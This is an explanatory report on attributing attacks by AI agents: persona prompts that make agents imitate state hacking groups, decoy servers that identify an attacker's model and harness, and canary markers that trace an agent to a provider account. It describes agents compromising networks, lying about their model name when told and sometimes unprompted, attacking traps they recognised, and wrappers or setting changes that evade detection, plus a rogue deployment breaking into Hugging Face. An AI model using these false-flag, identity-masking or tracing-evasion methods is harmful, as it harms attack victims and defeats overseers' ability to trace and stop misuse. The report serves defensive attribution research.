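A defending agent had 30 minutes to secure the network before each attack, which lasted about five and a half hours. The defender ran on Opus 4.6 in half the runs and on alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, in the other half. Five personas, two networks and two defenders made 20 combinations, and the researchers ran each once.

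### What the agents did

The researchers counted all ten enterprise runs as compromises. The agents took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. On the military network, no run counted as a win for the attacker. Nine ended with no machines captured, though the researchers called one of these a draw because the attack had crashed the exercise's console. In the tenth, the agent captured two machines after the defender's session had ended.

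This division is slightly less clear-cut than it looks. The researchers counted a run as a compromise if the attacker took control of the domain (the system that manages accounts across a Windows network) or captured at least three machines. The APT44 persona captured only two firewalls from the Opus defender on the enterprise network, but they still counted that run as a compromise. Even so, the network clearly mattered far more than the persona.

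All 20 runs opened with scanning, a search for network services and password guessing. Two of the military runs got no further. A defender who stops an intruder at the edge of the network will see little beyond these three techniques, which would not identify a human group either.

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs (all ten, according to another part of the paper), the agents logged in to Velociraptor with its factory-set password and used it to control the network they were attacking. Velociraptor is a tool that lets defenders run commands on all the machines they manage. No group's profile includes this takeover, and the agents did it under every persona, so it would not help an investigator tell the personas apart. It is more useful for monitoring, since a company can change the password and watch for unexpected logins.

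### Scores against the groups' profiles

To measure the likeness, Balassone and colleagues compared the techniques in the enterprise runs with each group's ATT&CK profile.

| Persona | Machines captured (Opus 4.6 defending / alias2-mini defending) | Observed techniques that appear in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 / 12 | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| APT29 | 3 / 6 | 33 of 41 | 80% |
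| APT41 | 4 / 11 | 27 of 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | 2 / 10 | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 8 / 10 | 21 of 38 | 55% |

Precision is the share of observed techniques that appear in the group's profile. Across its two enterprise runs, the APT29 persona used 41 techniques, and 33 of them are in APT29's profile:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{33}{41} \approx 80\%$$

Recall is the share of the profile that the agent reproduced. The paper's appendix lists 60 APT29 techniques that would have been possible on these networks. If all 33 matches are on that list,

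$$\text{recall} = \frac{33}{60} = 55\%$$

The researchers give lower figures of their own, between 4% and 34%, for how much of a profile the agents reproduced, but do not explain how they calculated them.

An agent can get high precision with low recall by using a few techniques that nearly every group uses. A long profile makes this easier, and the researchers lengthened the profiles by including techniques linked to a group only through software it has used. If a group once used a password-stealing program, the techniques that ATT&CK lists for that program count as the group's own.

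The paper's abstract describes the imitation as good enough that someone could plausibly mistake it for the real groups. That is hard to reconcile with the discussion, which cites the 4% to 34% and states that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The paper's explanation is that the personas look alike early in an intrusion and differ later. The case for convincing imitation therefore depends on the later stages.

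### How much of the likeness came from the persona

The researchers scored each persona only against its own group. The 80% for APT29 would mean much more if the same 41 techniques had scored, say, 30% against the other four profiles.

The appendix lists 60 techniques for APT29, and 34 of them are also on its list for APT28, which belongs to a different Russian agency. At least 20 of the techniques marked as observed under the APT29 persona are on the APT28 list. By this rough check, the APT29 runs would have scored about 50% or more against APT28, while the Lazarus persona scored 55% against its own group.

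The experiment also had no run without a persona, but an earlier study by much of the same team included a run close to that. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) sent Opus 4.6 into the same two networks with a single general prompt, which told it to behave like a state group and named APT28, APT29, APT41 and Lazarus as examples. This agent took over Velociraptor too.

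It also used two of the three techniques that *Synthetic APTs* presents as marks of particular personas:

- Pass-the-Hash, the supposed mark of APT28. In the later experiment it also appeared under APT41, APT44 and Lazarus.
- DCSync, the supposed mark of APT29, in which an intruder poses as a domain controller and asks the real one for everyone's password data. It also appeared under APT44.

The third technique, the supposed mark of APT41, was tampering with PAM, the part of Linux that checks logins, to record passwords. The APT28 persona did this too. The researchers list the technique among those outside the official profiles, so it is an odd way to identify any group.

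On the military network, they considered the APT29 persona's phishing emails the closest match to any group's real behaviour. The agent with the general prompt had also sent phishing emails there, exploiting the same webmail flaw.

The shared prompt probably explains much of this. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published it, and the later experiment reused it for all five personas. It tells the agent to try default passwords and Pass-the-Hash before slower methods, and lists DCSync as a way to gain higher privileges. An agent following it would have produced some of these "marks" under any persona.

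Chance may account for some of the remaining differences. The two APT29 runs on the enterprise network recorded 31 and 16 techniques. If the combined total of 41 counts each technique once, only six occurred in both runs. By the same calculation, the two Lazarus runs shared 20 of 38 techniques. The defenders differed between the two runs, which would explain part of the variation. But since two runs of one persona can differ this much, a single run of each is not enough to show that two personas differ.

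The labels are another weakness. The researchers had the same model read the logs and match the actions to ATT&CK techniques, and a reviewer then checked its reports. They don't mention hiding the persona from the reviewer, who may have been more willing to accept a match with the expected group.

### Why the agents behaved alike

Balassone and colleagues argue that if real groups adopt AI agents, their techniques will become more alike, because the agents learned from the same data and use the same tools. This is plausible because agents in the ten campaigns that Unit 42 tracked already shared habits, such as dividing their commands with headings.

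The experiment is weak evidence for this, though, because it held almost everything constant. The five personas behaved in much the same way, but they all used the same model, harness and tools, and on each network they started from the same place and could find the same default passwords. Five real groups might choose different models, write their own harnesses and attack networks with different weaknesses.

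The researchers acknowledge that the model and the harness may have shaped the results. In their preliminary test with an independently built harness in a different simulated network, the APT28 and APT29 personas again scored between 55% and 80%, so imitation probably does not depend on one harness. The test does not establish whether agents built on different models would resemble each other.

If agents behave alike because they share software, their behaviour should help to identify that software. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that named the right model family in 98% of sessions from the attacker's shell commands alone, though it only had to choose among seven models in one scenario. But many operators may use the same model, and this kind of evidence can be forged. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) cites earlier research which found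 that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's behavioural fingerprint.

### How well techniques identified human groups

Imitation can weaken attribution by technique only to the extent that techniques already distinguished real groups. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, found that only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK (34%) had at least one technique that the catalogue linked to no other group. The most common technique, getting someone to open a malicious file, was linked to 79 groups, so observing it gives slightly less than one bit of information about which group is responsible.

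Some techniques probably look unique to one group only because the record is incomplete. For example, ATT&CK listed APT28 as the only group that floods networks to knock them offline, but many other attackers surely do this too.

Combinations of techniques may be more useful. Saha and colleagues compared pairs of groups by dividing the number of techniques both groups use by the number that either uses, and the average was only 0.07. Incomplete reporting could also lower this figure. The lists that Balassone and colleagues used for APT28 and APT29 overlap far more, at about 0.39, partly because they leave out techniques that their two networks could not have elicited.

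For most groups, a single technique was already poor evidence before AI agents existed. Agents could also make combinations of techniques less reliable, because a persona prompt can include a group's whole published list. Habits that analysts have noticed but never published cannot go into such a prompt unless the imitator discovers them independently, so they should stay useful for longer. However, outsiders cannot check an attribution that rests on unpublished habits.

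### False flags made by agents

Balassone and colleagues conclude that false flags are now "trivially accessible to any actor with model access". Attempting one certainly takes less work now. The Olympic Destroyer forgery required a real Lazarus program, whereas a persona requires only a few pages of text based on a public web page. An attacker can switch from imitating a Russian group to a North Korean one by replacing those pages.

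The researchers never asked an analyst to name the culprit, so we don't know whether the imitation would deceive anyone. A suitable test would give analysts the victims' logs from several runs of each persona, mixed with logs from runs without a persona and from real intrusions. Guessing among the five personas would be right 20% of the time. The false flag would be working if analysts picked the imitated group much more often than that, unless they could also tell the agents from the real groups.

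An analyst who knew APT29 would have had good reasons to doubt that it was responsible. The persona prompt describes operations that last months or years and leave few traces, but on the enterprise network the Opus defender detected the agent after about two hours from alerts about password guessing. In the earlier study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues asked for stealth, and the agent still set off thousands of alerts. A similar mismatch exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery.

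### What the agents did not imitate

Balassone and colleagues report that under all five personas, the model did not use phishing emails to gain entry, write custom malware, set up encrypted control channels or remove its traces. However, their appendix marks an encrypted channel as observed for APT29. The agents of GTG-20006, the operator that public reporting ties to Midnight Blizzard, did rebuild malware and prepare phishing.

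Malware often identifies a group better than techniques do. Saha and colleagues found that 73% of the groups in ATT&CK had software that the catalogue linked to no other group. In Malpedia, a larger database, the share was only 24%, mainly because most of the groups there have no software on record. An imitator would need more than a persona prompt: it would need a copy of the group's malware or a convincing substitute. This is possible because old samples circulate among researchers, as the reuse of APT1's code showed. The absence of custom malware doesn't rule a group out, because some state groups now prefer commodity tools.

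The experiment could not test infrastructure or accounts. The agent started with an attack machine and an entry point, so it never had to rent a server, register a domain or pay for anything. A real imitator would have to do these things without reusing anything from its own earlier operations, which the hackers behind Olympic Destroyer failed to do.

The agents made no systematic effort to erase their traces, so a victim's logs would have kept much of the order and timing of their actions. An operator could tell an agent to delete those logs, but copies on a separate logging server would survive unless the agent reached that server too. This was sometimes possible on the enterprise network, where several personas got into the defenders' central monitoring system.

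The researchers also chose the targets, whereas real groups choose victims according to what their customers want. A false flag would have to include victims that fit the imitated group, which means extra work for an operator who wants different ones. For example, a spy who needs a freight company's records can copy Lazarus's techniques, but he still has to break into the freight company.

This kind of false flag could be visible at the model layer. A harness normally sends its standing instructions to the model with every request, and this persona prompt begins with the statement that the model is APT29. A provider that kept its logs could read the plan for the deception and see which account paid for the requests. An operator who ran an open-weight model privately would avoid this, but the persona would still be in the harness's files, and investigators have repeatedly found such files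 on exposed servers.

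## Decoy servers that identify an attacker's model and agent software

A defender who can see only the target machine can still choose what an intruder finds there. Security teams have long set up honeypots, decoy systems with no real use, to attract intruders and record what they do. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini et al., November 2026) describes honeypots that also identify an AI agent's model and its agent software, or harness. In the paper's tests, decoys that asked for a model's name and for written text picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of attacks. Another decoy picked the right harness out of four in 92% of attacks.

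In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42 could identify DeepSeek and Hermes Agent because the agent had exposed the operator's files. The defender in these experiments sees only the requests that reach the decoy and any commands that run on it. The researchers call their decoys shibboleth traps, after the Bible story in which a mispronounced word revealed which side a speaker was on.

### A request the agent has to answer

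One decoy imitates a server that holds deployment keys and passwords for a set of power substations. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program opens a connection by sending a description of itself. The decoy adds a required field to this description for the name of the model the program uses. If the name is missing, malformed or on a list of common false answers, the decoy returns an error and restates what the field requires. It never gives an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.

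Once connected, the agent can request the keys for a site. The trap then asks it to write an entry for the operators' log, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It releases the fake keys after accepting the last text. Many companies require such paperwork before a change to important systems, so an agent has little reason to find the request odd.

Earlier honeypots for AI agents, from late 2024 onwards, relied on prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the model will read. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about one of these honeypots, concluded that AI hacking agents existed but that attackers had barely begun to use them for mass hacking. In 2025, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky) added planted credentials and endless loops designed to exploit the weaknesses of language models.

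Prompt injection now works poorly for identifying a model. Pasquini and colleagues had five models attack the MCP trap and similar servers that used a standard published injection instead. The MCP trap's compulsory field produced the agent's own model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the injection did so in none of 30. After the researchers excluded runs in which the agent had seen a machine name containing "trap", 21 injection runs and nine compulsory-field runs remained. The agent recognised the injection in all 21, and in 12 of them it called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection. No agent treated the compulsory field as hostile in the other nine. An injection written for the purpose might do better, but it would still have to avoid looking like an instruction from a stranger.

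### The first valid name

Agents often give several names, even when nobody has told them to lie. Across the three traps that asked for a model's name, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. In one run, Grok 4.6 sent the MCP trap 123 opening messages with 69 different entries in the name field. The most common false names were those of retired models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that these names are common in training data, or that some models learned them from other models' output.

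The defender therefore needs a rule for choosing among the names. Pasquini and colleagues take the first name that has the right format, refers to a language model and is not on their list of known false answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 sent six names of older models, then its own, then another false one. The rule skips the first six and picks the seventh.

The rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name without checking it. It failed mostly when an agent never gave its true name. Because the rule needs no earlier recordings, it can also identify models that the researchers have never tested. In a small deployment on the internet, a trap identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the tests had included neither the model nor the harness.

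### Comparing how models write

The second method uses the text that the agent had to write. It breaks each word into overlapping sequences of two to five characters, so "rotate" yields "ro", "rot", "rota" and so on. Each sequence gets a weight that is higher if it is frequent in this text and rare in others. The weights for one text $x$ form a long list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and the average over the $k$ texts from one attack is that attack's fingerprint:

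$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(x_i)$$

For each known model $m$, the defender stores a template $T_m$, the average fingerprint from a few attacks that the defender ran with that model. A new attack gets the label of the template it most resembles:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \cos(f-\mu,\; T_m-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the stored fingerprints. Subtracting it removes what the models have in common, such as words about substations and rollbacks. The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, regardless of how much the agent wrote.

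To add a newly released model, the defender only has to record a few attacks with it. But the rule always picks the nearest known model, so it misidentifies any model that doesn't have a template.

The combined method uses the declared name if there is a valid one and the writing style otherwise. The table shows the share of attacks in which each method correctly identified the model. The A2A trap is a similar decoy based on Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to exchange messages.

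| Method | MCP trap | A2A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 88% | 90% |
| Style only, familiar tasks and harnesses | 45% | 54% |
| Style only, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Style only, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Combined | 90–91% | 92% |

Identifying the model from style alone is right about half the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing among 15 models. Adding style to the names agents declare raises accuracy by only two or three percentage points, so the reported 90 to 92% depends mainly on agents giving their names honestly.

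Some models are much easier to recognise than others. Style alone identified Grok 4.6 in 81% of its runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%. The right model was among the three nearest templates in 67% of attacks on the MCP trap and 78% on the A2A trap, so a defender could at least use style to shortlist models.

Agents received one of seven tasks, from finding vulnerabilities to stealing data, and each task had five wordings. The traps had an advantage they would lack on the internet, because the researchers had refined them against five of the same 15 models. The refinement was automated: Claude Opus 5 designed the traps, the five models attacked them, and another agent tried to tell the attackers apart, over repeated rounds. Proprietary models were underrepresented because the most capable ones refused to attack.

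### Masked passwords, slow answers and parallel requests

A harness has little effect on what a model writes, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate trap to identify the harness. The trap imitates a controller that installs software on a group of machines. Its log shows that the last installation failed. The log also contains three credentials, any of which will let the agent continue.

Some harnesses hide secrets in a tool's output before passing it to the model, and each has its own rules about what counts as a secret. The model receives a shortened credential that won't work, so it has to use one that its harness left whole.

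| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

If the agent logs in with the three-part token, its harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code. Using the password rules out only OpenClaw. An agent that sends back a shortened credential reveals more, because Hermes Agent and OpenClaw shorten secrets in slightly different ways.

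Next, the agent asks the controller to retry the installation, and the trap waits 150 seconds before answering. Nothing warns the agent of the delay, so it probably leaves its harness's default time limit in place. One harness may cut the connection at that limit, while another leaves the command running and lets the model work on something else. The trap records when the connection closed and whether other requests arrived in the meantime. For example, a request cut off after 30 seconds is consistent with only one of the roughly 20 harnesses whose code the researchers had read.

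The trap also gives the agent several failed machines to check. A model often issues all the checks in one step. Some harnesses run them at the same time, so the requests overlap, while others wait for each answer before sending the next.

Each observation leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the defender keeps those that appear in every set. Some observations are weaker because the model, rather than the harness, could have caused them, for instance by setting its own time limit. Strong observations identified the harness in 44% of the runs and were never wrong. Weaker ones correctly identified it in another 47%. The method failed in six runs. At least three of these had only four to six requests each, too few to produce a usable observation.

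The 92% is a good result for rules the researchers wrote before the test, but the test was small, with only six models. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the behaviour attributed to the harness may have come from the model. A system an operator has assembled privately, as in the BOSSAI case, may have defaults that match nothing on the researchers' list.

Harness defaults are also easy to change. An operator can edit a time limit in a settings file, and can rewrite the masking rules of an open-source harness with a coding agent, probably within an hour. As with Bianco's artefacts, finding out which details identify the software used to be harder than changing them, but the paper now lists those details and its code is public. A new version of a harness could also change its defaults without the operator doing anything.

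### Agents told to lie

Changing what an agent calls itself is easier still. Pasquini and colleagues added a few sentences to the agents' standing instructions, telling them never to reveal their model and to give a particular false name instead. Six models then attacked the A2A trap, with gaining access as their only task. They gave the false name in 92% of runs.

| Method | No instruction to lie | Told to lie |
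|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | 95% | 8% |
| Style only | 81% | 77% |
| Combined, as designed | 100% | 8% |
| Combined, accepting only names with a stored template | 100% | 79% |

The combined method failed along with the declarations because it accepts any valid name without checking it against the style. The researchers' repair, in the last row, accepts a name only if the defender has a template for that model. This worked in the test because all three false names belonged to models outside the 15. An operator could defeat the repair by telling the agent to call itself Grok 4.6, which has a template. A defender could compare the declared name with the style and distrust both if they disagree, but identification by style is wrong too often for a disagreement to show which one is false.

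The 81% for style also does not show a general improvement on the 54% in the main test, because this experiment used fewer models, one task and conditions that the classifier had already seen. The small drop from 81% to 77% suggests that telling a model to hide its name leaves its writing largely unchanged. But the researchers did not tell the agents to change how they write. An operator could do that, or have a second model rewrite each text before the agent sends it, and either would take only slightly more effort than giving a false name.

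Almost a third of the runs in the main test produced a false name without any instruction to do so, which means a false name does not prove that the operator wanted to hide something.

### Fingerprints from commands and web browsing

The earlier system recognised model families from shell commands, so it didn't need the agent to declare its name or write prose. But Pasquini and colleagues point out that its tests included only one model from each family, and that it did not try to identify the harness.

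Web browsing provides another kind of trace. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 14 models from their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses as the models looked up facts on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, ranged from 0.96 for the easiest model to recognise on one set of tasks to 0.45 for the hardest on another. The average over the four sets was about 0.75 for a complete session but only 0.27 after ten recorded events, so a brief visit may not be enough to identify a model.

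These fingerprints depended heavily on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one harness and tested it on another, it did little better than chance. Training on both raised the score back to 0.74 to 0.81. Writing style depended much less on the harness in the shibboleth tests, losing at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar one. This is probably because the model writes the prose, while the harness affects how the model receives a page and how quickly it can click.

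Pauses between actions were the most useful clue in browsing, and adding random delays badly weakened a classifier trained on ordinary sessions. When the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions, it largely recovered by relying on what the agents clicked and typed. Giving every model the same browsing procedure cut the classification score on one set of shopping tasks from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining raised it to 0.96. These disguises work until defenders can collect labelled examples of them, which is easy in a laboratory but harder when nobody knows what the operator changed.

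Researchers can also identify the agent software while holding the model constant. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source web agents on the same OpenAI model and recorded how they set up encrypted connections, what their web requests contained and how they behaved in the browser. This avoids the problem in the shibboleth test of Claude Code, where one model always came with one harness.

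Models may become harder to tell apart. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that ten coding agents had recognisable habits, but that similar models behaved alike, as did models trained on one another's output. The operators who collected Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models may therefore have passed some of Claude's habits on to those models.

### Whether agents notice the decoy

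A decoy server is useful only if the agent enters it and stays. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested three models small enough to run locally against well-known open-source decoys, called honeypots. The agents identified 19% of the honeypots without help and 97% when the prompt explained the known signs of one. With that prompt, they wrongly suspected the one real service in only 0.7% of cases. The signs appeared about equally often in both conditions, so the agents without the explanation had usually seen them but not recognised what they meant.

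An agent could work out some signs of a decoy unaided. One agent noticed that a server accepted nonsense usernames and passwords, and another noticed that a web page had a last-modified date in 1993. But the prompt described decoys whose flaws other researchers had already published. A new shibboleth trap has no published flaws at first, although Pasquini and colleagues expect any deception to lose value as it becomes known. They see their automated design process as a way to keep producing new traps.

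Recognising a trap doesn't always keep an agent out of it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study in which Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3 compared 21 models with 47 human security testers. According to the company's *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* page, the models fell for deception 78.5% of the time and the testers 37%. Models that had identified a trap in their reasoning still attacked it about 73% of the time. The study used questionnaires, so agents in real attacks might behave differently, and Horizon3 sells security testing.

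Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, saw something similar in full attacks on test websites. They ran ARTEX, an attack tool that hackers had used against Japanese companies, with a DeepSeek model. In ten runs, ARTEX identified some item as a decoy in its final report, but in five of those it still presented a different planted secret as genuine. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different harness, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The difference could come from the model, the harness or the instructions, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

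The placement of the bait also matters. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small model ignored every decoy placed beside a real leaked key, used the key and obtained the protected records after six requests. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a fake one, another small model used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak without adding any bait also prevented all 20 thefts, so the bait helped to detect the attacker but did not make the records any safer. The shibboleth traps follow the same principle by putting the questions between the agent and its target, although a real network may offer an easier route around them.

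In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an honest agent that already had a valid key found the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. A decoy can therefore catch agents whose operators meant no harm. Identifying the model and harness won't show whether the operator meant harm, since an honest company and a criminal may both use Hermes Agent with DeepSeek.

An intruder that leaves quickly may not provide enough evidence to identify its model or agent software. Roh and colleagues describe software that can prolong the visit. It moved ARTEX from the real website to an isolated copy after a median of five or six requests, and the agent often kept attacking the copy successfully. Nobody appears to have combined this with shibboleth traps, but a longer visit should let the traps collect more evidence. The software would have to recognise an intruder that came back from a different address, which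 the experiment did not test.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend public funding for agent honeypots and want current honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents. The data would show how common each model and harness is among attackers. Without knowing that, nobody can say how much identifying an attacker's model and harness narrows the search.

### How many operators remain

Fifteen models and four harnesses make 60 possible combinations. If all were equally common, identifying the right one would supply $\log_2 60$, or about 5.9 bits, of the information that investigators need to single out an operator. Out of 1,000 possible operators, about 17 would remain:

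$$\frac{1000}{15 \times 4} \approx 17$$

This is the best average result that these categories allow, and it assumes that every identification is correct. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, the accuracy in the tests (about 90% for the model and 92% for the harness) lowers the average to roughly 4.5 bits, which is enough to narrow 1,000 operators to about 43. An agent's style is harder to disguise than what it says about itself, but it is also less specific. If the operator has told the agent to lie and the defender has only a style classifier that is right 54% of the time, identifying the model provides about 1.2 bits instead of 3.1.

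Operators also do not choose evenly among models and harnesses. If 300 of the 1,000 used DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, correctly identifying that pair would still leave 300 candidates. Some models and harnesses are often used together, so identifying both adds little to identifying one. A rare combination could narrow the search to far fewer than 17 operators, but an operator who knew this could switch to a common combination in a day or two at most, by the estimates for the Zhuhai operator.

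Identifying the software can still help with monitoring. If several companies see the same unusual combination of model and agent software in one week, they have a reason to compare their logs for shared servers or scripts. Knowing the model may also tell a defender which provider to contact, although the provider will need more specific evidence to find the customer, such as marked content from the decoy that appears in the customer's requests.

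## Tracing an agent to the account behind it

A model provider that learns only that an agent attacked a freight company on Tuesday can do little, because thousands of its customers may have been running agents that day. It needs something specific to search for in its logs. Chocron and colleagues propose that someone with the authority to investigate put a distinctive marker, which they call a canary, into text the agent is about to read. The harness sends that text to the model, and the marker ends up in the provider's log beside the customer's account.

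Identifying the model cannot replace tracing the account, since all of a provider's customers share the same few models. A watermark hidden in a model's output can show which model produced a text, but not whose account paid for it.

### From a file name to a customer

Suppose the freight company notices the intrusion while the agent is still working through folders on the company's database server. It calls a police unit registered with the model providers. On the unit's advice, the company adds a file named manifest_K7Q2XD.csv to a folder the agent has not opened yet and sets an alarm that goes off when anything lists that folder.

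The alarm goes off at 14:06. The harness includes the list of files in its next request, so the file name enters the log of whichever provider runs the model. The police don't know which provider that is, so they send the file name and the time to every participating provider. Each searches the sessions active around 14:06. One provider finds the name and looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or give the account details to the police if the law allows.

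Chocron and colleagues let only registered authorities, not victims, send these requests. This limits the providers' workload and makes it harder to use the system to unmask strangers. The search also gives investigators a specific session to name in a court order.

The marker is easy to place when the agent talks to people, because a victim can put it in a reply. An agent that chooses its own next step is harder to reach. Some may keep returning to one place or move through a network in a predictable order, but others follow only a broad pattern, such as attacking one kind of company. For those, the authority has to plant markers at many likely targets in advance. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested this against agents whose next move is uncertain.

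### How long the code has to be

The file name contains a random code of six letters and digits. There are 36 possibilities for each character, so the code has $36^6$, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. If the provider handled 10 million calls in the time window and each contained one random code of the same length, the expected number of chance matches would be

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{36^6} \approx 0.005.$$

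The code therefore supplies about 31 bits of information, while identifying both the model and the harness among 60 combinations supplies at most 5.9.

Real calls can contain many random strings, because agents often read session tokens, file hashes and record numbers. With 1,000 six-character strings in each call, the provider should expect about five chance matches. Doubling the code to 12 characters lowers the chance of even one match to about two in a billion, with no added drawback. In their hacking tests, Chocron and colleagues used standard identifiers with 122 random bits, which make chance matches practically impossible.

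Even a code that never matches by chance can lead to the wrong person. If the freight company's own staff paste their server logs into an AI model to ask what happened, the file name will appear in their session too. An intruder who spots the code could also email it to strangers whose agents read their mail. The provider therefore has to check what else the session contains, and whether the code arrived at 14:06 or an hour later.

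### Signals carried by meaning

An operator who expects such codes can put a program between the harness and the provider to rewrite incoming text. Chocron and colleagues call this program a wrapper. The wrapper may delete anything that looks like an identifier or have another model reword everything.

The proposed countermeasure to wrappers is the semantic canary, a property of a text's meaning or style rather than a particular string. For example, a person posing as a victim on a phone call with a scam agent might keep returning to one topic, or a web page might read like the site of a small local business. The provider cannot find such properties by matching text, so it runs a classifier over the sessions.

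Any one of these properties will appear in many innocent sessions, so the authority draws $k$ properties at random from a list of $n$ and works them all into the text. The provider reports a session only if it finds at least $m$ of the $k$.

The operator may know the whole list, but not which properties the authority drew from it or which of the agent's conversations contain them. To be safe, he has to change every listed property in everything the agent reads. This should damage the agent's work because the agent needs that information. For example, a scam agent that can't tell a frightened victim from an impatient one will write less convincing replies.

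How much he has to remove depends on the numbers. One of the hacking tests used a list of 28 properties, drew seven and required five. An operator escapes if he removes at least three of the seven. If he always removes the same $s$ properties and does so perfectly, his chance of escaping is

$$\sum_{\ell=3}^{7}\frac{\binom{s}{\ell}\binom{28-s}{7-\ell}}{\binom{28}{7}}.$$

Removing a quarter of the list gives him a 22% chance of escaping, and removing half gives him 81%. He can be certain only if he removes 24 of the 28. The provider can make escape harder by requiring fewer matches. If three of the seven are enough, removing half the list gives him only a 19% chance, but more unrelated sessions will match.

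### Results of the tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the idea on simulated conversations, web pages and small hacking challenges. The table shows how often the search found a marked session or text.

| What the provider had to find | Text passed on unchanged | Text reworded | Text reworded by a wrapper that knew the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code in a conversation | About 100% | About 20% | Not applicable |
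| 3 of 5 properties in a web page | Nearly 100% | Not reported | 82% |
| 5 of 7 properties in a hacking challenge | 100% | 97% | 84% |

The first column covers rogue deployments and careless operators, who have no reason to filter what their agents read, so a single code is enough for them. Some honest web agents strip content from pages before sending them to the model, which can remove a code hidden in a page's metadata. Codes in the visible text survived at least 60% of the time, even when a language model did the stripping.

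Rewording destroyed most codes in conversations, although the researchers had told the wrapper to leave reference codes unchanged. The wrapper was a small model and probably garbled them, as it would have garbled the names and numbers a scammer needs.

The researchers tested this trade-off in the hacking challenges, where an agent running on a small Qwen model attacked 15 simple websites and succeeded in 51% of attempts. When they added a wrapper with instructions to look for codes, the agent's success rate fell to 9%. The model still received 77% of the codes placed in file names and 70% of those in visible record numbers.

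That looks like a lot to give up for partial protection, but a better wrapper could probably avoid much of the loss. The one in the test was a second copy of the same small model, and it replaced suspicious strings in incoming pages without restoring them. An operator could instead use software that keeps a lookup table. It would change manifest_K7Q2XD.csv to file_1 before the name reached the model, then put the real name back into any command the model wrote. The agent could still open the file, and the code would never enter the provider's log. The table would have to cover every string that might be a code, so a marker made of ordinary words, such as an invented project name, would be harder to catch.

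Tests of semantic canaries show that many properties survive rewording, but they don't clearly show that removing them ruins the agent's work. The agent solved 46% of unmarked challenges. After the researchers added five properties to the pages, it solved 21% without a wrapper and 25% with a wrapper that had been given the list of properties. They attributed the odd result to the small sample of 28 sessions. The properties that survived best were those stating a page's purpose, which fits the theory, but the researchers tested each of these in only 10 to 18 marked sessions.

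False matches are a larger obstacle for semantic canaries than for codes. When a match required five of the seven properties, 3.8% of unmarked hacking sessions matched. If 100,000 similar sessions were active in the time window, the provider would have 3,800 to examine, far more than the short ranked list that Chocron and colleagues intend staff to review. The authority could mark the same agent three times and keep only the sessions that matched every time. That would leave about five false matches if the errors were independent, but it would have only about a 60% chance of catching an operator whose wrapper knew the list.

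In the largest test, with 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, the classifier wrongly detected each property 0.5% of the time. If such errors are independent, requiring two of the nine properties to match produces about 90 false matches in 100,000 sessions, and requiring four produces practically none. But requiring four also makes it easier for the operator to evade detection. When a wrapper had the list of properties, the search found 92% of marked conversations if it required two matches, but only 47% if it required four.

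Searching for a code takes comparatively little computing. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text in the numerical form that models read took about half as long as searching it letter by letter. At that rate, searching 10 million sessions would take about 770 times as long as searching 13,000, and a provider could divide the work among many machines. Searching for properties takes more resources because the provider has to keep recent sessions ready for the classifier.

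### When the search leads to someone else

The account the search finds may belong to another victim. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's report was using stolen keys, so a canary would have led to their owners. The provider could still cancel the keys, warn the owners and check which network addresses the thief had used. Those addresses might belong to a proxy, but they would be a better lead than the account holder's name.

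When access is resold, the search stops at the reseller, whose single account may carry the requests of thousands of customers. An established reseller such as OpenRouter could find the customer by searching its own records. A reseller that opens accounts under false names to get around a provider's rules has little reason to help, and may keep no records. In a rogue deployment, the account can belong to the provider, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

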